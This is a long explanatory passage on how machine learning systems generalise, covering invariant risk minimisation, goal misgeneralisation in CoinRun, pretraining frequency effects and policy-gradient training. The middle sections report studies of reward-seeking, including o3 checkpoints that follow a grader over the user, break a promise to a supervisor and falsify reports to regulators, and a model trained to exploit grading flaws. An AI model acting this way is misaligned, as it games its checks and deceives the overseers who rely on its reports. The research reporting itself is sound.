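Comparing the two training sets shows that colour is the less trustworthy cue, because it is right 80 percent of the time in one and 90 percent in the other, while shape is right 75 percent of the time in both. Mixing the sets hides this difference. Arjovsky and colleagues built invariant risk minimisation on this observation. The method looks for features for which the same final classifier is the best possible in every training set. Colour fails this requirement because the best classifier should be 80 percent confident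 in it in one set and 90 percent confident in the other.

The practical version adds a penalty to the objective:

Σ_e [ R_e + λ · (slope_e)² ]

Here R_e is the average error on training set e, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The slope is the rate at which R_e changes as all the network's scores grow by the same factor. It is zero if the network's confidence is right for that set. A network that relies on shape, with 75 percent confidence, has a slope of zero in both sets and incurs no penalty. A network that relies on colour, with 85 percent confidence, is penalised because its confidence is too low for one set and too high for the other.

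The colour-reader's squared slope is about 0.0075 in each set, and its average error is 0.14 lower than the shape-reader's. The penalty therefore needs a weight, λ, of at least 19 before the colour-reader scores worse overall than the shape-reader. In practice, developers have set λ far higher. *Fishr* (2021), which proposes a related remedy of making the variance of gradients similar across the training sets, lists the settings of the original experiment. A random search over 50 trials had arrived at a λ of about 91,000, with a warm-up period of 190 steps.

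Such particular settings suggest that the method needs careful tuning, and it proved fragile in later tests. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) applied it to another version of the coloured digits, using the original code and two ways of dividing up the training data. The method never did better than ordinary training. Removing the colour from the images worked perfectly, but that requires someone to know in advance that colour is the problem.

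*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) swapped the cues, making colour stable and shape unstable. The swap doesn't change the abstract problem, but it made the failures of the practical version of the method more evident. The outcome therefore depends partly on how the network processes colour and shape.

Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who proposed invariant risk minimisation, compared it and many other such remedies with ordinary training in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They used seven collections of images and gave every method the same kind of network and the same search for good settings. No remedy beat well-tuned ordinary training by more than about one percentage point on average. Remedies had looked better in earlier studies partly because those studies often compared a carefully tuned remedy with a less carefully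 tuned baseline.

A deeper difficulty is that every remedy has settings, such as λ, which the developer has to choose without seeing data from the new domain. Developers usually keep whichever version scores best on held-out examples from the training domains. On the coloured digits, this method selects a network that reads colour and scores 85 percent over one that reads shape and scores 75 percent, so it discards the networks that the remedy is meant to produce.

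Work from 2025 and 2026 has limited what can be concluded from the tie but has not provided a reliable remedy. If Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues are right about the popular tests, a tie on them is only weak evidence about cases like the coloured digits, where the change in the shortcut greatly harms performance. The *DeconDTN-Toolkit* experiments suggest that choosing the settings also remains difficult. Without examples from the new domain, or someone who already suspects a particular cue, a developer still has no dependable way to identify the network that avoids the shortcut.

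### A goal can be a shortcut too

The same thing can happen when a system learns to act rather than to label. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent (the program that chooses the moves) starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for getting the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, although the agent can follow the second rule without recognising a coin.

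The computer generated the levels at random, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a few. The agent learned to reach the end reliably. Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random within the level. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

Langosco and colleagues also looked at what the agent had learned. The agent consists of a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead, and an actor, which chooses the moves and learns from the critic's estimates. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and highest just before the agent passed the end wall. A visible coin made no discernible difference to them. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there. Evidently the critic had learned to track the wall, while the actor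 had learned to keep moving in the same direction. So even if a critic had the right goal, the actor trained on its estimates might not.

In another experiment, an agent was trained in mazes where the reward was a yellow diagonal line. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem, so the agent could match either the shape or the colour. It chose the yellow gem 89 percent of the time. The model trained on coloured digits used colour because it was the more reliable cue, but here colour and shape had been equally reliable, so the preference must come from the network and the way it learns. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied the question on a much larger scale, with over 100 training sequences of one or more tasks and more than 250 unfamiliar environments. It also found that salient features drive how agents generalise.

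An agent can learn a stand-in goal even if it matches the reward imperfectly in training. In Langosco and colleagues' third game, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and nearly every key led to a reward. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless and the delay could only lower its return. One likely reason is that the agent picks up keys more often than it opens chests, which makes collecting keys an easier goal to learn.

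### Lost skill and misdirected skill

Bhatia's puzzle model lost its skill on the easy boards, where it tried to slide a tile that could not move, an action that serves no goal. The CoinRun agent kept its skill but used it to reach the wrong place. Researchers call this second failure goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays capable in a new setting but pursues something other than what its training was meant to reward.

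Langosco and colleagues define what it means for a network to pursue a goal by comparing two explanations of the path an agent has taken. Either the agent was heading for some destination, or it was following an arbitrary fixed rule for moving, with no destination. If the agent earns little reward in the new setting but its path is more probable under the first explanation, the failure counts as goal misgeneralisation.

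They worked this out for a small grid with one target square. One simulated agent always walked to where the target had been in training. The first explanation gave its path a probability of e^(−14.1), compared with e^(−30) for the second, so it was practically certain that the agent was heading somewhere. Another agent had memorised a route and got stuck when it started from a different square. Its figures were e^(−72) and e^(−69), and the probability that it was heading anywhere was about 7 percent. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so researchers usually have to judge from the behaviour, helped by tests like the passable wall.

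A system that has lost its skill may cause accidents, but one that competently pursues the wrong goal can use what it has learned to bring about outcomes nobody intended.

Goal misgeneralisation also differs from a badly chosen reward. If a developer rewards the wrong thing, the system can score highly while doing something undesirable. In CoinRun the reward was correct, and the agent scored poorly on it once the coin had moved. The agent was trained only on levels where the coin was at the right-hand end, so pursuing the coin and heading for that end earned the same reward.

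### What happens when the coin moves

If agents fail because two goals earn the same reward in training, adding levels that separate those goals should help. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Agents ran past the coin to the end far less often when just 2 percent of training levels had a randomly placed coin, and larger shares reduced the failure further. Even the agent trained without any such levels collected the coin slightly more often than chance, as measured against an agent for which the coin was invisible.

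Although the objective weights each kind of case by its frequency, 2 percent is enough to favour "go to the coin" because it earns exactly as much reward as "go right" on the other 98 percent of levels. In the coloured digits, however, answering by shape was ten points less accurate than answering by colour on the ordinary training images, so the reversed images would have to make up more than 13 percent of the total to favour shape.

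Moving the coin within part of the level can be enough. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, and the agent then found coins anywhere. Varying the goal's position helped less in a maze, where Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese that always lay somewhere in a region around the upper right corner. As they enlarged the region, the agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. The habit may have persisted because heading for the corner is still a good way to start when the cheese is always near it.

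*CoinRun* (2023) describes a method in which an agent first trains in the standard way, with the coin always on the right, and then continues to learn without reward information on levels where the coin can be elsewhere. It presents the result as correct goal generalisation. The method still requires access to levels where reaching the coin and moving right require different actions, and the developer of a system in general use may not know what the equivalent situations would look like.

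### When the grader is the cue

Moving the coin during training means that running right no longer reliably earns reward, so training can correct the mistake. But the stand-in goal of doing whatever the grader rewards always matches reward during training, however varied the tasks are. The grader is the process that scores a model's answers, such as a program that runs tests on its code.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what, according to that representation, the grader rewards. A model can earn a high reward without being reward-seeking in this sense. The CoinRun agent earned a high reward in training, but as far as anyone knows it had no representation of a grader.

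In one of their examples, a user asks for an odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even ones. A version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave an even number. The researchers picked this example for its clarity, so it doesn't show how common such behaviour is. It is also hard to measure reward-seeking by putting a grader's preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise the test.

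They therefore changed what the model had learned about the grader. They trained one copy of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader rewards one style of code and the user prefers the opposite style. A second copy trained on documents with the two preferences swapped. The measure of reward-seeking is

rate(grader prefers A, user prefers B) − rate(grader prefers B, user prefers A)

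where each rate is how often that copy's code is in style A. If the model followed the user, the difference would be negative. Putting the two in conflict matters, because a model that learned only about the grader's preference might reasonably conclude that users want the same thing.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of o3 that included no safety training. The styles were harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The conflicts were between the grader and either the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover the combinations and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

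On average, the checkpoints acted in line with the grader, and more so later in the run. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the gap changed comparatively little. This is good evidence against the explanation that later checkpoints just absorb documents better, since that should have widened the other gaps too. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python problems and on a task involving a promise. It was smaller on two other sets that the researchers examined in detail, and the evidence there was mixed.

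The promise task let them study honesty as well as style. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish the job. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set reverses these roles.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
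|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87 percent of the time before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing did not make it less honest. Documents that taught the opposite reduced the rate to 9 percent. The late checkpoint's honesty thus depended heavily on what the documents taught it about the grader, and much less on what they taught it about the developer. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

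To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to versions of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, however, it showed the version trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this partly to the original model, which already leaned that way. The change between early and late checkpoints of o3 is therefore more informative than the size of the gap at any one checkpoint.

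The method also detected models that cheat. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its grading. For one of the coding styles, the gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in this version. In a similar pair based on Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

These results may not hold for every model trained with reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The effect did not appear. This was one person's course project, and Olmo's training may differ from o3's in amount or tasks. The null result therefore doesn't refute the earlier one,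 but it makes it harder to assume that any such training will lead to reward-seeking.

### Variety can favour the wrong general strategy

Varied training helped in CoinRun because it included cases where pursuing the stand-in goal lost reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that this remedy may fail against reward-seeking. A model that correctly anticipates what the grader rewards scores well in every environment, so adding environments doesn't penalize its reward-seeking.

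More varied training may even make matters worse. *Physics of RL*, a theoretical paper based on a mathematical toy model, hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

Rough arithmetic makes the idea plausible. Suppose a habit that works in only one environment starts out a thousand times as common as reasoning about the grader, and each round of training doubles the weight of whatever earned reward in it. After twenty rounds in that one environment, both have doubled twenty times, and the habit is still a thousand times as common. If the twenty rounds are instead spread over twenty environments, each with its own useful habit, each habit doubles once, while reasoning about the grader doubles twenty times and ends up about 500 times as common as any of them.

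In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in the environments can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, however rare it is at the start. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety this takes. On logarithmic scales, the boundary between the conditions where reward-seeking becomes dominant and those where it doesn't is nearly a straight line.

Seeking reward works across environments, but in many of them, so does reading the instructions carefully and solving the task as intended. A model that has already learned to follow instructions starts out using this second strategy far more often. As long as the grader rewards only what the developer wants, both strategies earn the same reward, so variety alone does not favor either one. Where the grader makes mistakes that a model can anticipate, seeking reward earns more. The risk that training will favor reward seeking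 should therefore be greatest when developers add many new environments faster than they can check the graders.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Such measurements could show whether variety has this effect in large models.

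## What learning to predict text makes a model good at

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text before any grader scores its output. At that point, the model should be good at skills that help predict text and weak at skills that rarely help.

### The next-token objective

Pretraining splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and lowers the average error

L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

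Here x_t is token number t, T is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gives x_t based on the tokens before it. This average is called the cross-entropy. It equals the entropy of the text, which is the unpredictability no model can remove, plus a penalty that is zero only if the model's probabilities match the real frequencies in every context. The standard objective weights every token equally, but *Hierarchical Grading in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes giving structurally important tokens more weight.

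If a skill helps with a share f of all tokens and raises the probability of the right token from p₀ to p₁, learning it lowers the average error by f · ln(p₁/p₀). Take a billion tokens of text and three skills:

| Skill | Tokens it helps with | Probability of the right token | Total error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing commas slightly better | 50,000,000 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 990,000 |
| Continuing lists in alphabetical order | 10,000 | 0.1 → 0.9 | 22,000 |
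| Continuing lists in reverse alphabetical order | 67 | 0.1 → 0.9 | 150 |

The frequencies are invented, but the factor of 150 between the two kinds of list is roughly the ratio that *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) estimated for web text. A barely noticeable improvement with commas is worth 45 times as much as learning alphabetical order and more than 6,000 times as much as learning reverse alphabetical order, though most people would consider the two orderings nearly the same skill.

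When the context leaves a question open, the training objective rewards a model for matching how often each answer occurs. In ordinary English, "may" expresses possibility about 83 percent of the time ("it may rain") and otherwise mostly permission. A model with no other information gets its lowest average error, 0.46, by giving possibility a probability of 83 percent. Giving both senses 50 percent raises the error to 0.69. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) found that models trained on general text lean towards the more common sense of "may" and "must" when the context is ambiguous. Models trained on text closer to what children encounter showed no consistent leaning, possibly because their training data contained too few examples.

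A model also has to predict what kind of document it is continuing. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) examined 802 answers to mathematics problems in which Olmo-3-7B had started a paragraph with "Okay". At that word, the model's internal state resembled its states on reasoning traces (solutions written as a train of thought) more than its states on any other text. After 255 more tokens, 77 percent of the most similar states still came from reasoning traces, compared with about 60 percent at ordinary paragraph openings. In web pages, the same word caused only a brief shift. Whether a model shows a skill may therefore depend partly on whether the text so far resembles text whose writers used that skill.

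### Rare tasks and improbable answers

McCoy's group reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better on tasks that are common in text, and on questions whose right answer is probable text. They also expected probable inputs to help, but less. They predicted these effects even for tasks with a single right answer, where probability ought to be irrelevant.

Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a decoded sentence is

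P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate sentence accounts for the coded message, and the second measures how probable the sentence is as English. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every sentence but one, so the second makes no difference. A trained network only approximates the first factor. If the right sentence seems to fit the message 1,000 times better than a rival, but the rival is 10,000 times more probable as English, the network rates the rival ten times more probable overall.

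McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading models, on a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, which people in online forums use to hide spoilers. They took 100 sentences from a news site, made a less probable version of each by swapping in unlikely but grammatical words, and then shuffled the words of that version to make the least probable one. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the original sentences correctly and 13 percent of the shuffled ones. When it made mistakes, it tended to produce more familiar English, for example decoding the odd name "Annathon" as "Annabeth".

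The effect of input probability was smaller, as predicted. When GPT-4 encoded sentences in the cipher, it got 21 percent of the probable ones right and 11 percent of the improbable ones. GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference.

To test the effect of a task's frequency, the researchers compared common and rare tasks that need practically the same procedure. These are GPT-4's results:

| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
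|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | shift of 1 | 82% | shift of 2 | 2% |
| Forming an acronym | from first letters | 76% | from second letters | 3% |
| Calculating | 9/5 · x + 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | 7/5 · x + 31 | 0% |
| Sorting words | alphabetical order | 80% | reverse order | 32% |
| Writing Pig Latin | ending "-ay" | 39% | invented ending "-uv" | 13% |

Sorting numbers served as a control, because web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82 percent on ascending order and 80 percent on descending order.

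Although these models read tokens rather than letters, both could spell more than 99 percent of a thousand single-token words, so they had the letters available. Decoding a shift of 2 is equivalent to decoding a shift of 1 twice, but the intermediate text is gibberish, and the models were bad at producing improbable text.

Frequency doesn't explain everything. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in the web text that McCoy and colleagues searched, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. Its training text may have had a different mix of shifts, since explanations of ciphers tend to use the smaller ones. The researchers also used simple prompts, and they argued only that rare tasks are harder for such models, not impossible.

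### The same tasks after reasoning training

In 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem step by step before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. On the cipher, o1 was right 92 percent of the time when the answer was highly probable text and 47 percent when it was highly improbable. Both scores were far higher than GPT-4's, but o1, like GPT-4, still did better when the answer was probable.

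With o1, the difference between common and rare tasks almost disappeared. It formed acronyms from first letters with 100 percent accuracy and from second letters with 99.9 percent. But scores this close to 100 percent can hide a difference in difficulty, and harder tests revealed one. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was clearly better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse. It decoded ciphers with shifts of 12 and 13 equally well when the sentences were probable, but did worse with 12 when they weren't. It also used far more reasoning tokens on the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks, even though its accuracy was the same. On the other three tasks, it used about the same number of tokens for both versions.

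o1 is two years old, and current models may well reach the ceiling on the harder lists too. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) proposes a test that has no ceiling. It gives small open models random strings of letters and asks which shift produced them. No shift is a better answer than any other, so a stable preference can only come from the model.

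### Familiar tasks with a changed rule

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took tasks that models did well and changed a rule that most texts assume. For example, 27 + 35 is 62 in ordinary arithmetic but 63 in base 9, where a carry happens at nine instead of ten. The procedure is the same, and the prompt states which base to use. Other tasks used a version of Python that counts list items from 1 instead of 0, chess with the knights and bishops swapped, and guitars with retuned strings.

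A model might fail only because it misunderstood the instruction, so Wu and colleagues added a simpler question for each changed rule, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did much worse under the changed rules than under the usual ones, as did the other three models in the study. In some arithmetic tests, accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

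All the models added more accurately in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so these appear more often in text, even though 9 and 11 are closer to base 10. Giving GPT-4 up to sixteen worked examples narrowed the gap with base 10, but the gap remained large for bases 9, 11 and 16, and each additional example was helping less.

Because the prompt states the rule, the right answer to a given prompt stays the same. The shift is therefore in the inputs, as with the 15 puzzle's easy boards. The changed versions may also be slightly harder, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Base 11 needs an extra digit symbol, and sums in base 9 are a little longer on average. These differences can hardly explain a fall from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

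These results describe models from 2023. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reasoning models on addition and multiplication problems in base 10 and base 7, using numbers of one to ten digits and 32 attempts per problem. Every model solved every base-10 addition problem at least once. In base-7 multiplication, the models failed all 32 attempts on an average of 40 percent of the problems. This comparison changes the operation as well as the base, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the unfamiliar base. The 10,240-token limit on answers may also have contributed to the failures, since attempts at base-7 multiplication averaged 7,391 tokens.

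The smallest model got 8 percent of three-digit additions in base 7 right at the first attempt, but it solved 98 percent within 32 attempts. Blind guessing would have solved at most about a tenth in 32 attempts. The model evidently had a procedure that worked in base 7 but carried it out unreliably. None of the eight models is among the strongest of late 2026.

Changed facts cause similar trouble. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) asks models the same questions about a database before and after altering its contents, so that the new correct answers contradict what a model may have memorized. GPT-5.4-Mini's score did not drop on questions that only required looking up one cell, but it fell 10 percentage points on questions that combined tables and 19 on those that needed the longest reasoning. Stronger models lost less, but a gap remained.

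### How many examples a concept needs

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) studied the link between frequency and accuracy in models that connect images with text. It found that each equal gain in accuracy on a concept takes exponentially more examples of it. In symbols,

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀ n

where n is the number of training examples that contain the concept, and a and b are constants. If b were 5 percentage points, going from 100 examples to 1,000 would add 5 points at a cost of 900 examples. Going from 100,000 to a million would add the same 5 points and cost 900,000.

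Under this formula, ten times as much data of the same kind raises accuracy by the same amount for every concept, so the gap between common and rare concepts closes only once accuracy on the common ones approaches 100 percent. Improving accuracy on rare concepts by adding examples of them takes far less data, which helps explain why developers don't rely only on enlarging the whole dataset.

The formula describes a correlation, and rare concepts may also be harder to recognise or label. Mayilvahanan's experiment with CLIP is better evidence of cause, because the researchers deliberately changed the share of drawings in the training data. Both results concern image models from 2024, and the exact relationship may differ in today's language models.

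### Five small kiwis

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a study by researchers at Apple, altered the word problems in a widely used test of school mathematics. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The small ones still count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, not 185. All the models in the study did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant details like this than on the originals.

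The next-token objective may explain this. School problems rarely mention a number that the solution doesn't need, and "but 5 of them" often introduces a subtraction. A model trained to predict such text could learn to use every number, a shortcut much like relying on the ruler in the skin-cancer photographs. This explanation predicts a fall in accuracy, but so do others.

The kiwi question misleads people as well. Readers normally assume that a detail is there for a reason, so some pupils would wonder whether the small kiwis were meant to count. Without human scores on the same altered problems, it is hard to tell how much of the drop is specific to language models.

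Results on variants that change only names and numbers are harder to interpret. If a model gets 90 percent of 100 problems right, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so a drop of two or three points may be due to chance. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, which would lower a model's accuracy even if it had memorised nothing. These objections are weaker for the large drops that the irrelevant additions caused.

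The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier. Irrelevant material also doesn't always do harm. Liu and colleagues gave four DeepSeek models pairs of unrelated mathematics problems. With several attempts allowed, the models solved 36.2 percent of the second problems when they saw only that problem, and 57.2 percent when the prompt also contained an answer to the first. But that prompt, unlike the kiwi problem, warned that the second problem was a different one, and it also told the model to think step by step, so the gain may have come from the instructions.

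### The case for general procedures

In 2022, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that a network which learns to predict text accurately is "learning a world model". He has since said that these networks generalise "dramatically worse than people", The Yale Review reports. His two statements are compatible, because a model of the world can be real and still have large gaps.

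The best argument for Sutskever's earlier claim is that networks don't have room to memorise their training text. The podcaster Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, calculates that Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 has about 0.07 bits of storage for each token it was trained on. A table of the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers, for example, would need roughly 8 × 10¹⁹ entries and could never fit, but addition with carrying needs only the hundred sums of two single digits and a short rule.

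A general procedure also reduces the training loss more than a narrow one, because it lowers the error in every case it covers. A single procedure for putting words in order, with the direction as a setting, would lower the error on both kinds of list in the table above. The model would then need to learn very little extra to produce the reverse order, which is too rare to be worth learning separately.

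In the same interview, Karpathy says that pretraining both stores knowledge and builds "little circuits and algorithms". He suspects that models rely too much on the stored knowledge, which holds them back, and that agents are weak when a task goes beyond the kinds of data found on the internet. He would like a way to remove much of the knowledge and keep the problem-solving part.

*A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (Karvonen, 2024) describes a network of 50 million parameters trained to predict the next character in written records of chess games. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. It learned to play at a rating of about 1300, roughly the level of a club beginner, and 99.8 percent of its moves were legal. To test whether the network kept track of the board, Karvonen trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the contents of each square from its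 internal activity, and reported that they worked very well.

One reader replied under the heading *99.2% square accuracy is consistent with 50% position accuracy*. An error rate of 0.8 percent on 64 squares is about one wrong square for every two boards, so up to half the boards could contain a mistake. Even so, a network that gets nearly every square right must have computed most of the position from the list of moves.

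Broader training data also helps by including more examples of rare tasks. Web text contains about 60 times as many examples of the shift of 13 as of the shift of 2, so a training set 60 times larger would contain about as many examples of the shift of 2 as the old one did of the shift of 13. Later models may also have trained on the puzzles McCoy and colleagues used, since they published them online.

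Developers can speed this up by choosing what training data to add. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, all by players rated 1800 or higher. Willison (2024) thinks this explains why, at the time, only OpenAI's language models showed any talent for chess. Karpathy, quoted in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, says users are "slightly at the mercy of whatever the labs are doing". Whether a model succeeds through a general procedure or through plenty of examples hardly matters to someone who only wants the task done, until they give the model an unfamiliar task.

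### Recall, recombination and procedure

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) distinguishes models that reproduce memorised text or test answers from models that have learned a method that saves work across many tasks. It adds that such a method can itself consist of recombined memorised pieces. Addition, for example, combines a general rule for carrying with memorised single-digit sums. Many of those sums are different in base 7, so someone who has mastered carrying may still make mistakes there.

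Some tasks have too many possible problems for a model to succeed by recalling whole answers. The models that Liu and colleagues tested solved additions of ten-digit numbers, and almost none of those sums can have been in their training text. For the same reason, Karvonen's network could not have recalled whole answers for most of the chess positions it was given after the opening.

The kind of mistake GPT-4 made also suggests that it was guessing a plausible sentence rather than shifting letters. Given a sentence about there being another reason, encoded with a shift of 8, it produced "Say what you, think and then be silent". These are real English words with almost no connection to the message. If GPT-4 had counted through the alphabet and occasionally slipped, its decoded messages would have contained misspelt words.

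As problems get longer, accuracy should fall faster for a model that follows a procedure than for one that recalls answers, because each extra step is another chance for error. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy at addition fell much more slowly with the number of digits in base 10 than in other bases, and took this as a sign of memorisation. But a well-practised procedure would produce the same pattern, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. They also found that models that did better under the usual rules tended to do better under the changed ones, which pure recall would not explain.

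The cleanest way to rule out recall is to control the training data. The researchers removed every position with a promoted pawn from the training data for Mészáros's chess network, so recall cannot explain how well it handled those positions. Outside researchers can rarely do this with a commercial model.

A model can have every skill a task requires and still fail to combine them. GPT-4 could spell almost any word and could usually form an acronym from first letters, but it got only 3 percent right when asked to use second letters. On the same task, o1 got 99.9 percent right. Step-by-step reasoning lets a model write out each word's letters before picking the second, which turns the rare task into a series of common ones.

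## What reinforcement learning on checkable tasks strengthens

Reasoning models such as o1 learn from verifiable rewards, meaning a program scores each attempt, for instance by comparing the final answer with a known one or running tests on code.

### One training step

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem. The attempts differ because the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. A program gives a reward of 1 to every attempt with the right final answer and 0 to the rest. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

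Write π_θ(y | x) for the probability that a model with parameters θ responds to the prompt x with the text y, and r for the reward. The objective is the average reward,

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ]

where the average covers the training prompts and the model's own responses to them. A checker that outputs only 0 or 1 has no slope for gradient descent to follow. The policy-gradient formula gets around this by using the slope of the model's own probabilities:

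∇J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ ln π_θ(y | x) ]

The term ∇ ln π_θ(y | x) is the direction to move the parameters to make y more probable, and the reward determines how much weight each response's direction gets in the update. The formula doesn't depend on how the checker works, so any program that can distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones can supply the reward.

A widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the advantage of attempt i as

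A_i = (r_i − r̄) / (σ + ε)

where r̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of its rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Leaving out some safeguards against overly large steps, the update is

θ ← θ + η · Σ A_i ∇ ln π_θ(y_i | x)

With two successes in eight attempts, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success has an advantage of about +1.73 (0.75/0.43), and each failure has an advantage of about −0.58 (−0.25/0.43).

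| Successes in 8 attempts | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. But if all eight attempts at a problem fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model succeeds on 1 in 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success in eight is 1 − 0.9999⁸, or about 0.0008, so fewer than one group in 1,000 provides a training signal. That share rises to 57 percent at a success rate of 1 in 10 and to 99 percent at 1 in 2.

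The reward depends only on the final answer, as *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) points out, so every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a faulty step happens to lead to a correct answer, training makes that step more probable too. Over many attempts, these mistaken reinforcements tend to average out, as long as good steps appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones.

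The training signal also arrives late. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever told Patel that a model trained this way learns nothing from a long task until it proposes a solution. He expects developers to use value functions more, which estimate how well an attempt is going and could penalise a wrong turn long before the end.

According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, pretraining provides a token's worth of information for every token, whereas a pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit after thousands or even millions of tokens. The reward provides a full bit only if success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, it provides about 0.0015 bits on average.

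### The tasks that can supply a signal

This kind of training therefore works best on tasks that can be checked with little effort, that a model can attempt many times from the same starting point, and that it already solves occasionally. Karpathy, quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (November 2025), similarly said that the environment (the task together with whatever the model acts on) must be resettable, efficient and rewardable. Because the model must sometimes succeed, reinforcement learning depends on the earlier stages, pretraining and imitation, which determine what the model can do at the start. The base-7 multiplications that Liu and colleagues' models failed 32 times out of 32 would mostly produce groups of attempts that all score zero.

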